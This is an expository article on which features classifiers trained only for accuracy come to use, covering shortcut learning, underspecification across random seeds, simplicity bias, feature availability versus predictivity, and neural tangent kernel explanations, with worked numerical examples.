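# Training classifiers only for accuracy, and which features they come to use

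## What does training for accuracy ask of a classifier, and what does it leave open?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. It may sort photographs by which of a thousand kinds of object they show, or emails into "spam" and "not spam". Almost every modern classifier learns from examples. People label a large number of inputs with the correct category, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers match those labels. Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the program's answer matches the label.

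A feature is a function of the input that a classifier can use as evidence for a label. Examples are whether the animal in a photograph has pointed ears, how green the lower half of the picture is, and how strong some faint pattern of pixels is. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines the term very broadly, as any function from inputs to real numbers, and calls a feature useful if its value correlates with the label. Under this definition, a measure of how furry an image is counts as a feature, and so does a weighted sum of pixels that has no name.

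Engineers used to pick the features themselves. In computer vision, they wrote code that measured edges, corners or colours, and training set only the weight given to each measurement. In a deep neural network, training determines the features as well as the final decision. The network consists of layers of simple units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result, and training sets the weights in every layer. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions that the early layers of trained image networks closely resemble the edge detectors that engineers once designed. But the developer of a deep network, unlike an engineer who chose the measurements, doesn't know everything the classifier can use. When researchers say that such a network "chooses" or "prefers" a feature, they mean only that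 optimisation ended at a solution that uses the feature rather than at another solution.

### What the training procedure measures

Accuracy is a poor guide for adjusting weights because a small change to one weight usually flips no answers, so accuracy doesn't show which direction would help. Developers therefore have the network output a probability for each label, and they minimise the log-loss, or cross-entropy. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. For a single example, the loss is 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the correct label got a probability of 0.9, 0.693 if it got 0.5, and 2.303 if it got 0.1. Gradient descent computes which direction of change in each weight would lower the average loss, moves all the weights a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands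 of times. Fitting a model this way, with no further requirement, is standard training, which many papers call empirical risk minimisation, or ERM.

Both accuracy and log-loss depend only on the network's outputs and the labels. Two networks that give the same probabilities on the same inputs get the same score, whatever evidence each of them used. The best possible predictor is also defined only by its outputs. As Freiesleben explains, these follow from the conditional probability of each label given the input. The predictor maximises accuracy by giving the most probable label, and minimises log-loss by giving the probabilities themselves. A footnote adds that this optimum is not a single function, because its values are fixed only at inputs that the data distribution can produce. At any other input, all values are equally good, and this causes much of the trouble with learned features.

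A large network can memorise its training examples, so developers set some labelled examples aside at random and measure accuracy on those instead. As Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, a random split makes the two sets statistically alike, so the held-out test can reveal memorisation but not reliance on a peculiarity of the whole collection. One of their examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and the hospital's usual rate of pneumonia then allowed a reasonably good guess. Held-out scans from the same hospitals show the same tokens, so only a test with a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it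 later receives, could have exposed the problem.

### What a label contains

A label gives the class of an example but not the reason for it. A photograph of a cow on grass is labeled "cow", and nothing in the training data shows that the label is based on the animal's outline rather than the grass.

In large datasets, even the labels can rest on little human judgment. ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, was for years the main benchmark for image classifiers. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes how its labels were made. ImageNet's creators took class names from WordNet, a database of English words, and entered each name and its synonyms into several search engines. Each image's proposed label was the search term that returned it. Paid annotators then looked at a grid of candidate images for one class and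 selected every image that contained an object of that class, with instructions to ignore clutter. They never chose between classes and did not know which other classes existed.

This matters most for pictures with several objects. Tsipras and colleagues had new annotators identify every object in 10,000 ImageNet images and pick the main one in each. Of these images, 2,156 contained objects from at least two classes, and in 650 of those, most annotators picked a main object other than the one in the ImageNet label. A person looking at such a picture would have little reason to guess the ImageNet label. The models still predicted that label much more often than they would have by picking one of the objects at random.

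One of these classes is "pickelhaube", the spiked German helmet, which tends to appear in pictures that also show a larger and more prominent military uniform. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the networks learned an asymmetry in the dataset: uniforms often occur in images labeled "pickelhaube", but the helmets seldom occur in images labeled "military uniform". When both are present, "pickelhaube" is therefore more likely to be the label. They infer this from the models' answers and did not look inside the networks, so the mechanism is a conjecture, although it is hard to see how the models could have done so well without some regularity of this sort. Reassuringly, the same study found that the more accurate a model was on ImageNet, the more often annotators accepted its predictions as valid. Training a network to match labels does push it toward what people see in pictures, but leaves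 room for it to learn other things as well.

How much freedom a classifier trained for accuracy has in which features it uses depends on how the available features relate to one another. Two cases need separate treatment because the objective behaves differently in each.

### Redundant features leave a tie

Suppose that two features both predict the label perfectly in the training data. Write the label y as +1 or −1, and let x1 = x2 = y for every training example. Here x1 could be the shape of a cow and x2 the grass under it, in a collection where every cow stands on grass and no other animal does. Take all the classifiers that compute the score

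a·x1 + (1−a)·x2

for some a between 0 and 1 and answer with its sign. The number a expresses the classifier's reliance on x1, meaning how much its answers depend on that feature. On the training data the score equals a·y + (1−a)·y = y whatever a is, so every one of these classifiers is right every time. Log-loss does not separate them either, since it depends on the score and the score is always the same. A held-out test from the same collection reproduces the tie exactly.

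If the grass feature flips, so that x2 = −y, the score becomes a·y − (1−a)·y = (2a−1)·y. When a is above 0.5, the score has the correct sign on every input and accuracy is 100%. When a is below 0.5, the sign is always wrong and accuracy is 0%. At exactly 0.5, the score is zero and the classifier gives no answer. The value of a made no difference during training, but it now determines the accuracy, because the training data included no inputs on which x1 and x2 disagree and so did not settle how to classify them. This is the simplest form of the point in Freiesleben's footnote.

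A core feature is one that the designers meant the model to use and whose link to the label holds in new settings. A shortcut feature, which papers often call spurious, predicts the label in the training data, but the designers did not mean the model to use it, and it may fail elsewhere. Both definitions depend on the designers' intentions and on data outside the training set, so no calculation on the training set alone could tell core features from shortcuts.

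Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore solve the task by shape, by counting white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. It did well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to chance when location no longer predicted the category, so it had been using location. People typically classify these images by shape, but nothing in the training data favoured shape over the other two features.

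Geirhos and colleagues add that their network was fully connected, so every unit received all the numbers from the layer before. They say that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, could not have used this shortcut. Changing the architecture would therefore change which feature the network uses, even with the same images and loss. Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well. It determines which of the possible features the network uses, and it often favours those that are simple or easy for the network to extract.

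The chain rule of information theory gives a more general account of the tie. The information that two features jointly carry about the label is

I(y; x1, x2) = I(y; x1) + I(y; x2 | x1),

where the last term is what x2 adds for someone who already knows x1. In the cow example, with cows and other animals equally common, each feature on its own carries one full bit about the label, and the last term is zero. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, use this identity to argue that log-loss gives a network no incentive to account for everything in the input that bears on the class. Training increases the information that the network's final scores carry about the label. If those scores already carry all of it, any other evidence in the picture can go unused at no cost.

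They built an image classifier whose computation also runs backwards, so that each image corresponds exactly to a set of class scores plus a remainder that plays no part in the decision. They then combined the scores from one image with the remainder from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting pictures looked like the second image, yet the network gave them the same probabilities over all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the first. A search procedure produced nearly the same effect in ResNet-152, an ordinary network that does not run backwards. The experiment shows that a competitive classifier can leave out most of what a person would go by. However, the content it ignored was not strictly redundant, because the scores did not capture all the information about the label. The invertible network's first answer was wrong on 29.5% of ordinary ImageNet images, roughly on a par with its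 contemporaries.

### Complementary features create pressure to use everything

Few features predict a label perfectly. Most are wrong on some inputs, and different features are wrong on different inputs, so the loss depends on which features the classifier uses.

Take two equally common labels and three cues. The strong cue is right 90% of the time and each of two weak cues is right 80% of the time, with errors that are independent given the label. These percentages are the cues' predictivity, that is, how reliably each indicates the label in the training data. Using the strong cue alone gives 90% accuracy. To combine cues in the best way, weight each one by the logarithm of its odds of being right: ln 9 = 2.20 for the strong cue and ln 4 = 1.39 for each weak one. A single weak cue can never outvote the strong cue, but two weak cues that agree can, since 2.77 exceeds 2.20. The best rule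 therefore goes with the majority, and it is right in three situations:

- all three cues are right: 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576
- the strong cue and exactly one weak cue are right: 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.288
- only the two weak cues are right: 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064

The sum is 0.928, so the weak cues raise accuracy from 90% to 92.8%. The same probabilities determine the lowest log-loss that any predictor could reach with each set of cues.

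| Cues in use | Best accuracy | Best log-loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.693 |
| Strong cue | 90% | 0.325 |
| Strong cue and one weak cue | 90% | 0.252 |
| All three | 92.8% | 0.193 |

In the third row, adding one weak cue changes no answers, because the strong cue always outweighs it. Accuracy stays at 90%, but log-loss drops from 0.325 to 0.252. The weak cue shows when the strong one deserves less confidence. The two agree 74% of the time, and the strong cue is then right in 97.3% of cases, but when they disagree it is right in only 69.2%. A network that assigns 90% confidence to every answer is therefore underconfident when the cues agree and overconfident when they disagree, and log-loss penalizes both errors. "Training for accuracy" is thus a slightly loose description of what developers do, because the loss used to update the weights falls when a feature improves the probabilities,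 even if that feature never changes an answer.

*From Attribution to Action* (2025), a paper on training models to give better explanations, includes the general rule in one of its proofs: H(y | all the input) ≤ H(y | part of the input). Here H is the conditional entropy, which equals the lowest log-loss that anyone could reach with that information. The two sides are equal only if the rest of the input is independent of the label once the part is known. The rest is then perfectly redundant, and the same lowest loss can be reached with or without it. In every other case, the extra evidence makes a lower loss possible. The rule concerns the best achievable predictor on the full distribution. A real network with limited data may fail to find a weak cue or may mistake noise for one, but training still favors using any evidence that adds information about the label.

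Suppose the designers meant the classifier to use only the strong cue, and that in a new setting the two weak cues are right only 20% of the time. The majority rule's accuracy falls to 32.8%, while the strong cue alone would still give 90%. Even if the weak cues become merely uninformative, right half the time, the majority rule gets 70%. These drops occur even though nothing went wrong in training. A classifier that ignored the weak cues would have scored worse on the training distribution, by 2.8 points of accuracy and 0.13 nats, and nothing in standard training would have offset that lower score.

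Ilyas and colleagues write that developers usually train classifiers for accuracy alone, so classifiers tend to use any available signal, and a tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". They supported this with experiments on patterns that people cannot see. In their theoretical model, a classifier computes a weighted sum of features and predicts the sign of that sum. The loss is minus the average product of the sum and the label, so each feature contributes in proportion to its own correlation with the label, whether or not people recognise the feature.

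The claim is sound with two amendments. First, "any useful feature" should read "any feature that adds information". In the simplified loss, an exact copy of a feature already in use counts as a further gain, but under log-loss a copy adds nothing once the original has its best weight. Second, "equally predictive" means equal only with respect to the loss. Two equally predictive features can differ greatly in how easily a given network extracts them, and that difference matters in practice.

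### Underspecification in trained networks

Exact redundancy is a textbook simplification, and it takes experiments to find out whether ordinary training runs produce different classifiers that are equally accurate. Statisticians have long suspected that they do. In 2001 Leo Breiman introduced the term "Rashomon effect", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, which says that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" of the same data with about the same minimum error rate.

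The standard reference for deep learning is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022). It calls a training pipeline underspecified when the pipeline can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The cow and the grass are an example, because a good solution exists that is just as accurate as the others, but nothing in training selects it. The paper distinguishes this from a structural conflict, in which the predictor that scores best in training is the wrong one for deployment. The three cues are an example of a structural conflict, so better optimisation makes the problem worse in that case.

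D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, then a standard image network, on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Their mean accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, so by the usual criterion they were interchangeable. On pixelated versions of the images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. With 50,000 test images, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.2 points at most. The 50 networks had therefore learned different functions, but their accuracy on the ordinary test did not show this. D'Amour and colleagues found similar patterns in language models, in classifiers of retinal photographs tested on images from an unfamiliar type of camera, and in genomics.

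All 50 networks in that experiment lost more than 50 points on pixelated images, and changing the seed moved the result by only a few points either way. Most of the failure therefore came from the data, architecture and training procedure, which all the runs shared. A developer who trained many copies and kept the best one would have gained little.

Later research has mostly examined how equally accurate models differ. In *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad trained several models on the same data and constrained them to compute independent functions. The models learned predictive features that standard training had missed, which is direct evidence that ordinary networks do not use all the predictive information in their data.

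In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separate three things that earlier papers often treated as one: how many near-optimal models there are, how often those models disagree on individual inputs, and whether models that give the same answer base it on the same features. They trained pools of 100 small networks, varying one of three things at a time: the initial weights, the order of the data, or dropout (the random switching-off of units during training). Varying the initial weights often produced fewer near-optimal networks than varying the other two, but those networks disagreed with one another more, so the number of good solutions is a bad guide to how different they are. To compare which features the networks relied on, they used attribution methods, which assign each part of an input a share of the credit for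 a prediction. Networks with similar accuracy often gave different attributions for the same answer, most of all on tabular data when the initial weights differed. Apicella and colleagues note that attribution scores are an indirect measure and do not prove that the networks compute their answers in different ways.

*What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) compares two linear models whose features are known because the experimenter assigned them. The models estimated air temperature from partly different sets of chemical sensors. They had similar errors on later data, similar calibration (agreement between stated and actual uncertainty) and similar tolerance for noise in the inputs, but the gap between their readings changed systematically with the temperature. Two models can therefore pass three standard checks and still measure different things. The task was regression, not classification,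 and because Žliobaitė picked the sensors by hand, the example cannot show that training would arrive at both solutions unaided.

Underspecification also makes it harder to show that one model is better than another. In medical imaging, 86% of classification papers had a more than 5% chance that their claim to outperform a rival model was false, according to an earlier estimate that left out variation between random seeds. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) shows that such claims need more evidence when this variation is included.

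The problem persists in larger models. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser built around a language model of about two billion parameters. Such a recogniser makes a long series of classifications, each picking the next piece of text. Six training runs began from identical weights and differed only in the seed, which affected only the order of the data and dropout. Their word error rates differed by at most 0.04 points on held-out recordings from the training corpus, LibriSpeech, but by up to 8.57 points on a different corpus, Common Voice. The run with the lowest error rate on LibriSpeech had the highest on Common Voice. A recogniser with four times the parameters showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a spread of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

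More examples in which x1 and x2 agree cannot settle which of them to use; the data must include cases where they disagree. Ginjala and colleagues' results on the amount of data fit this fairly well. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the variation between seeds by a factor of 1.37. Going from 460 to 960 hours, with harder and more varied recordings added, reduced the variation on most measures but did not remove it. They also tried to separate the effect of variety from that of volume by holding the number of recordings fixed. The result pointed toward variety but was not statistically significant, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

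### Four kinds of feature

If the loss leaves so much open, it helps to know what a network might be picking up. Freiesleben takes a classifier that tells sweaters from shoes and distinguishes four kinds of feature that it could learn:

- definitional features, such as the shape that makes something a shoe
- likely features that people use too, such as shoelaces or the pleats of a sweater
- likely features that people do not use, such as a fine texture typical of sweaters
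- spurious features, which belong to the particular dataset, such as certain colours or backgrounds

The features in the list differ in whether their link to the label holds outside the dataset and in whether people use them to identify the object. Neither difference affects the log-loss. Sweater texture is hard to categorize because its link to the label is real and may well hold in new photographs, but hardly any classifier designer had it in mind. It is a shortcut if the word means "unintended", but not if it means "unreliable". The line between texture and background is not sharp either, since a weave that distinguishes sweaters in one shop's catalogue may not do so in another's.

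Freiesleben concludes that networks may use all four kinds of feature. The argument against the most pessimistic view, that they learn only spurious features, comes from transfer learning. Developers routinely take a network trained on one task, keep most of its weights and successfully adapt it to a related task with few new examples. Features tied to one dataset would not carry over. Freiesleben also speculates that, for pure prediction, there are probably many more useful features that people do not use than features that they do use. The success of transfer learning cannot settle whether this is true, because a texture typical of sweaters could carry over to a new clothing task just as well as shoelaces.

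## Which features does a network prefer when several predict the label?

In several experiments, networks' inductive bias led them to rely on the less reliable of two features, even though the other allowed a lower loss. Researchers attribute this to the preferred feature being simpler or easier for the network to extract. They have mostly used artificial data, where they can set the reliability and difficulty of each feature.

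### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of ordinary training to produce simple functions. Many researchers regarded it as a benefit, since it could explain why large networks do well on new data even though they could memorise their training data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, defined "simple" precisely and used the definition to show that the bias can also do harm.

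Shah and colleagues built inputs out of 50 numbers, each of which predicts the label by itself. In a "linear" coordinate, positive values go with one label and negative values with the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. In a "5-slab" coordinate, the values fall into five separate ranges that alternate between the two labels, so a classifier needs four thresholds. They define a feature's simplicity as the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. That number is one for the linear coordinate, four for a 5-slab and six for a 7-slab.

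To measure how much the network relied on a feature, they replaced its value in each test input with the value from another example picked at random. This keeps the feature's usual range of values but breaks its link to the label. If accuracy then falls to 50%, the network depended entirely on that feature. If neither the answers nor the scores behind them change, the network did not use it.

One dataset had a single linear coordinate and 49 more complex ones, called 5-slabs. Randomising the linear coordinate reduced the accuracy of fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks to chance, while randomising all 49 slabs at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The networks were able to learn the slabs, since networks trained on the same number of examples without the linear coordinate got every answer right. A wide network still used only the linear coordinate when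 there were 249 complex ones.

Shah and colleagues repeated the test with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection in one half and a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection in the other. A zero always came with a car, and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use the digit and ignored the photograph. Yet GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

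In these experiments, the photograph adds no information about the label once a network reads the digit, so Shah and colleagues also tested a case in which the loss favours the complex features. They added noise to the linear coordinate, so that for 10% of the examples its value fell in a narrow band around zero and carried no information about the label. The best accuracy with that coordinate alone was then 95%, while each of the 7-slab coordinates still predicted the label perfectly. A classifier that uses only the noisy coordinate has an average log-loss of at least 0.069 nats (10% of 0.693) on new examples, whereas the slabs allow a loss of zero.

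The networks used the noisy coordinate anyway. Their test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and it fell to about 50% when the experimenters randomised that coordinate. A search over learning rate, batch size, momentum and weight decay did not change this, although Shah and colleagues caution that other settings might. Training accuracy was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%. The networks seem to have memorised most of the training examples in the uninformative band, which would have lowered the training loss without any use of the slabs and so reduced the pressure to use every informative feature.

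These experiments all used data designed to contain one very easy feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) looked for the same bias in photographs, where nobody can list the features in advance. They call a network biased if it depends on only a few directions in the space of inputs, even though a second network could classify accurately using the remaining directions. To test this, they combined the part of one image that lies along those few directions with the rest of another image. A biased network gives the combination nearly the same scores as the first image. Networks trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and on a collection of bird photographs behaved this way.

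*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a natural counterpart of the noisy coordinate. In images where texture determines the class, networks often learned from a few low-frequency components (broad, gradual changes in brightness), although the many high-frequency components (fine detail) were more predictive.

*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) re-examines the digit-and-photograph images using a different method of identifying features, which keeps the top-ranked components in an analysis of the network's spectrum. With this method, networks generally did use the photograph. Shah and colleagues' finding therefore describes the result of ordinary training, not a limit on what the architecture can learn from those images.

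### Ease of extraction

Counting linear pieces works only if the experimenter built the features. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used a measure that applies to any feature a person can label. They fitted a linear classifier to predict the feature from the outputs of one layer of an untrained network. The classifier's accuracy shows how easily the feature can be read from that layer. For pictures of coloured, textured shapes, colour was easiest to recover, then shape, then texture.

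They then trained networks on pictures in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. After training, colour was easier to recover than shape, and shape easier than texture, which was the same order as before training. Sometimes the less recoverable feature of the two was even harder to recover than it had been from random weights. But recovering a feature shows only that it is present in a layer, not that the network's answers depend on it.

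A second experiment measured which feature the networks relied on. The inputs were strings of 32 bits. The first half contained an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the second half contained a hard one that requires an exclusive-or (whether two bits differ), which no linear layer can compute. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and Hermann and Lampinen varied how often the easy one did. The networks relied on the hard feature when the easy one was nearly useless, but they already preferred the easy feature when it matched the label only 80% of the time. The training set had just 256 examples, which may limit how far the result generalizes.

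### Availability and shortcut bias

In ordinary data, a feature's reliability is hard to separate from its ease of extraction, because a background that is easy to see may also predict the label well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, therefore built data in which they could independently set how well a feature predicts the label (its predictivity) and how easy it is to extract (its availability).

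Each example starts with a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers: z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean yμ, so it tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other. The best guess from one feature alone is its sign, and predictivity is the probability that this guess is right:

ρ = Pr(y = sign(z)) = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2)),

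where erf is the error function. A μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%, and a μ of 1.04 gives 85%. In the main experiments the core feature had a predictivity of 90%, the shortcut had at most that, and the two had a covariance of 0.6 within each class.

The network never receives z_s and z_c directly. It receives a list of 100 numbers,

x = α_s·w_s·z_s + α_c·w_c·z_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and the multipliers α_s and α_c are the amplifications. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut take up more of the input's variation, but does not change what anyone could infer about the label. Amplification therefore changes availability and leaves predictivity alone. The other way to change availability is nesting. Here the experimenters pass a feature through one or more layers of a random nonlinear network before adding it to the input, and the trained network has to undo that transformation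 to recover it.

To measure reliance, Hermann and colleagues asked the trained network to classify 900 points on an even grid of values of z_s and z_c. With each answer ŷ written as +1 or −1, their measure amounts to

reliance = |average of ŷ·sign(z_s)| − |average of ŷ·sign(z_c)|.

A network's reliance on the shortcut is +1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core feature. Its shortcut bias is its reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier for the same data.

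The subtraction matters because some use of the shortcut can be correct. If the shortcut is right 85% of the time, the optimal rule still uses it, giving z_c about 2.5 times the weight of z_s. The weight of z_s reaches zero when the shortcut's predictivity drops to about 78%, because the core feature then contains everything the shortcut indicates about the label. A positive shortcut bias therefore means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the statistics of the data justify.

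When the features were equally predictive, the networks preferred the one with the greater amplification. They preferred the shortcut even when it was less predictive if the ratio α_s/α_c was large enough. An illustrative network from Hermann and colleagues had a shortcut bias of 0.53. At a ratio of 64 and a shortcut predictivity of 85%, the bias grew with the depth of the network. Linear networks, whose units only compute weighted sums, showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, was enough to produce a bias. Networks with tanh units, which squash their input into a range from −1 to 1, behaved similarly. In the nesting experiments, where the amplifications were equal, the networks preferred the less deeply nested feature.

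### Pixel footprint

The most obvious way to amplify a feature in an image is to make it larger. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, trained a ResNet-18 on pictures that each contained two of ten simple features: three shapes, four colours and three textures. They then showed it pairs of features from different classes and recorded which feature determined the answer. The network's preference for a feature rose roughly in line with the number of pixels it occupied. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the ranking reversed. When they equalised the pixel counts, the network showed no preference for colour, shape or texture as such. Variation within a feature and similarity to another class's feature both lowered the preference for it.

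This is somewhat at odds with the order of colour, shape and texture that Hermann and Lampinen found. In their pictures, all three features belonged to the same object, so the features had no separate pixel counts to equalise. Their ranking may therefore reflect how strong each signal was in those pictures. Wolff and Wolff raise the same objection to well-known tests of whether networks classify by texture or by shape.

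Hermann and colleagues represented two hidden numbers by the colours of a circle and a square, and varied the circle's size. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the circle when it was larger than the square. At a size ratio of four, it did so even when the circle was less predictive than the square. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, so size alone could explain part of the reliance on backgrounds.

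One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The bird indicated the correct label 99% of the time. By the log-odds rule, a background that is right 95% of the time should get a weight of 2.94, against 4.60 for the bird, so if the two err independently, the background should never change the answer. But the more predictive the background was, the worse the networks did on birds in front of the wrong one, and the drop was far larger than for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background, removing the background's colour and covering it with noise all made the networks rely more on the bird. Pretraining on ImageNet reduced the problem, but these changes still affected a pretrained network.

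### What the neural tangent kernel explains

Hermann and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation, which uses the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. When a network trains on one picture, its weights change slightly, and so its score for every other picture changes as well. The kernel measures this spillover. For two inputs x and x′ it is

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩,

where ∇f(x) lists how much the network's score for x would change with a small change in each weight. If the same weights matter for both inputs, the kernel is large, and training on one moves the score of the other a long way.

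Computing K for every pair of training examples gives a matrix. Its eigenvectors are patterns of scores across the training set that the network learns independently of one another, and the eigenvalue λ of each pattern sets its speed. For a very wide network trained on squared error, the share of the error that remains along a pattern after time t is

e^(−ηλt),

where η is the learning rate. Suppose one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another an eigenvalue of 1. By the time training has removed 90% of the error along the first, 79% of the error along the second remains. Theorists call this spectral bias. A feature that matches a pattern with a large eigenvalue gets a head start, and any error that it removes no longer pushes the weights toward slower features.

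Hermann and colleagues used the kernel to ask how the learned function changes when one feature's amplification changes slightly. For a linear network, they proved that the function is equally sensitive to both features, whatever their amplifications. For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, the sensitivities differ by

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670·(a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸·(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹.

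Here ζ is the sensitivity to a feature, a is its amplification, and μ is the class mean that determines its predictivity. Everything outside the middle bracket is positive, so the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of a and μ. When two features are equally predictive, this is always the more available one. The network is more sensitive to a shortcut that is right 85% of the time than to a core feature that is right 90% of the time if the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's.

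The formula gives the direction of the bias but is a poor guide to its size, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative. The proof also assumes an infinitely wide network, very little variation within each class and a simplified form of the ReLU kernel. The kernel stays fixed during training only in what Morwani and colleagues call the lazy regime, where the weights barely move and the network learns no new features. Networks used in practice are closer to the rich regime, where the features change. The theorem therefore supports the experiments but can't replace them, and the proof doesn't establish the claim that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks.

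### Shortcut features in linear networks

In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found that linear networks can favour shortcuts too. The shortcut in their setting is not specially amplified, but most training examples fall into clusters that share it. A few examples form small clusters in which it points to the wrong label. A direction associated with a large cluster has a large eigenvalue, so the network learns it early.

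The imbalance also lasts after training ends. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster k has the size

π_k·m_k / (v + π_k·m_k²),

where π_k is the cluster's share of the examples, m_k is the distance of its centre from the origin, and v is the average variance within the clusters. Take a cluster with 45% of the examples and another with 5%, both with m = 1. With v = 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09, so the large cluster counts about five times as much. With v = 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.980, and the difference almost vanishes. Hermann and colleagues' proof assumed very small variance, which removes exactly this effect.

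The two results are consistent. Hermann and colleagues measure reliance beyond what is optimal, while the weights in Lim and colleagues' formula are those of the linear function that minimizes squared error on that training distribution. Their linear network relies on the shortcut because using it lowers the error on so many training examples. This reliance is a distortion only relative to another distribution, in which the rare clusters are common. So amplification does not bias linear networks, but they can still rely on shortcuts.

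Lim and colleagues also propose a way to measure availability in real datasets, by how closely a labelling of the training images aligns with the kernel's top eigenvectors. In a pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, the shortcut labelling had higher availability than the true labels. But they identified the shortcut labellings by hand after looking at what the network had predicted on test images, so this result is weaker evidence than a forecast made beforehand. A test with small patches in the corner of digit images is cleaner because they controlled the shortcut. Its availability rose as they enlarged the patch from one pixel to seven by seven pixels.

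### How the amount of data changes the preference

The experiments in which networks preferred an inferior feature don't show whether they would still prefer it with more data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often would not. It compares learning to compressing a dataset's labels into as few bits as possible. The total is the number of bits needed to describe a rule plus the number needed to correct its predictions. A complex rule takes many bits to describe, but those bits are counted only once, while the number saved by better predictions grows with every example.

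Suppose a complex rule takes 5,000 bits to describe and is always right. If the two labels are equally common and no other feature is useful, the rule saves one bit per example in encoding the labels, so it offsets its own length after 5,000 examples. If a rule with a negligible description is already right 95% of the time, the complex rule saves only 0.286 bits per example and needs about 17,500 examples. If the simple rule is always right, the complex one never shortens the total description. This would explain why Shah and colleagues' networks could learn the slabs when nothing easier was available, but ignored them when the noisy coordinate was present, even with the same number of examples. Marty and colleagues trained networks on partly synthetic data and found that, as the data grew, the networks switched features in the same order as an ideal compressor.

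*Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) gives further evidence from features based on parity. Each feature has d bits, and the label depends on whether a hidden half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. Knowing all but one of the relevant bits gives no information about the label, so the feature becomes hard to learn as d grows. Paren varies d to control availability and flips some labels to control predictivity.

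In one set of experiments, networks could predict the label from either of two features. One was 8 bits long and right 85% of the time, while the other ranged from 6 to 12 bits and was right 50% to 100% of the time. With at least 80,000 training examples, both a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP (a plain fully connected network), used the more predictive feature in every case. This considerably limits the scope of an earlier finding by Hermann and Lampinen, who saw networks prefer an easy feature to a more reliable one but used 256 examples.

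More data did not always help networks use the perfect feature. Paren also combined five easy features, each right 60% of the time, with one perfect feature of up to 14 bits. The MLP and the transformer both fitted 8,000 training examples almost completely, but mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it had 10 bits or more. When every batch contained new examples, so the networks could not memorise them, the MLP improved but the transformer often got worse.

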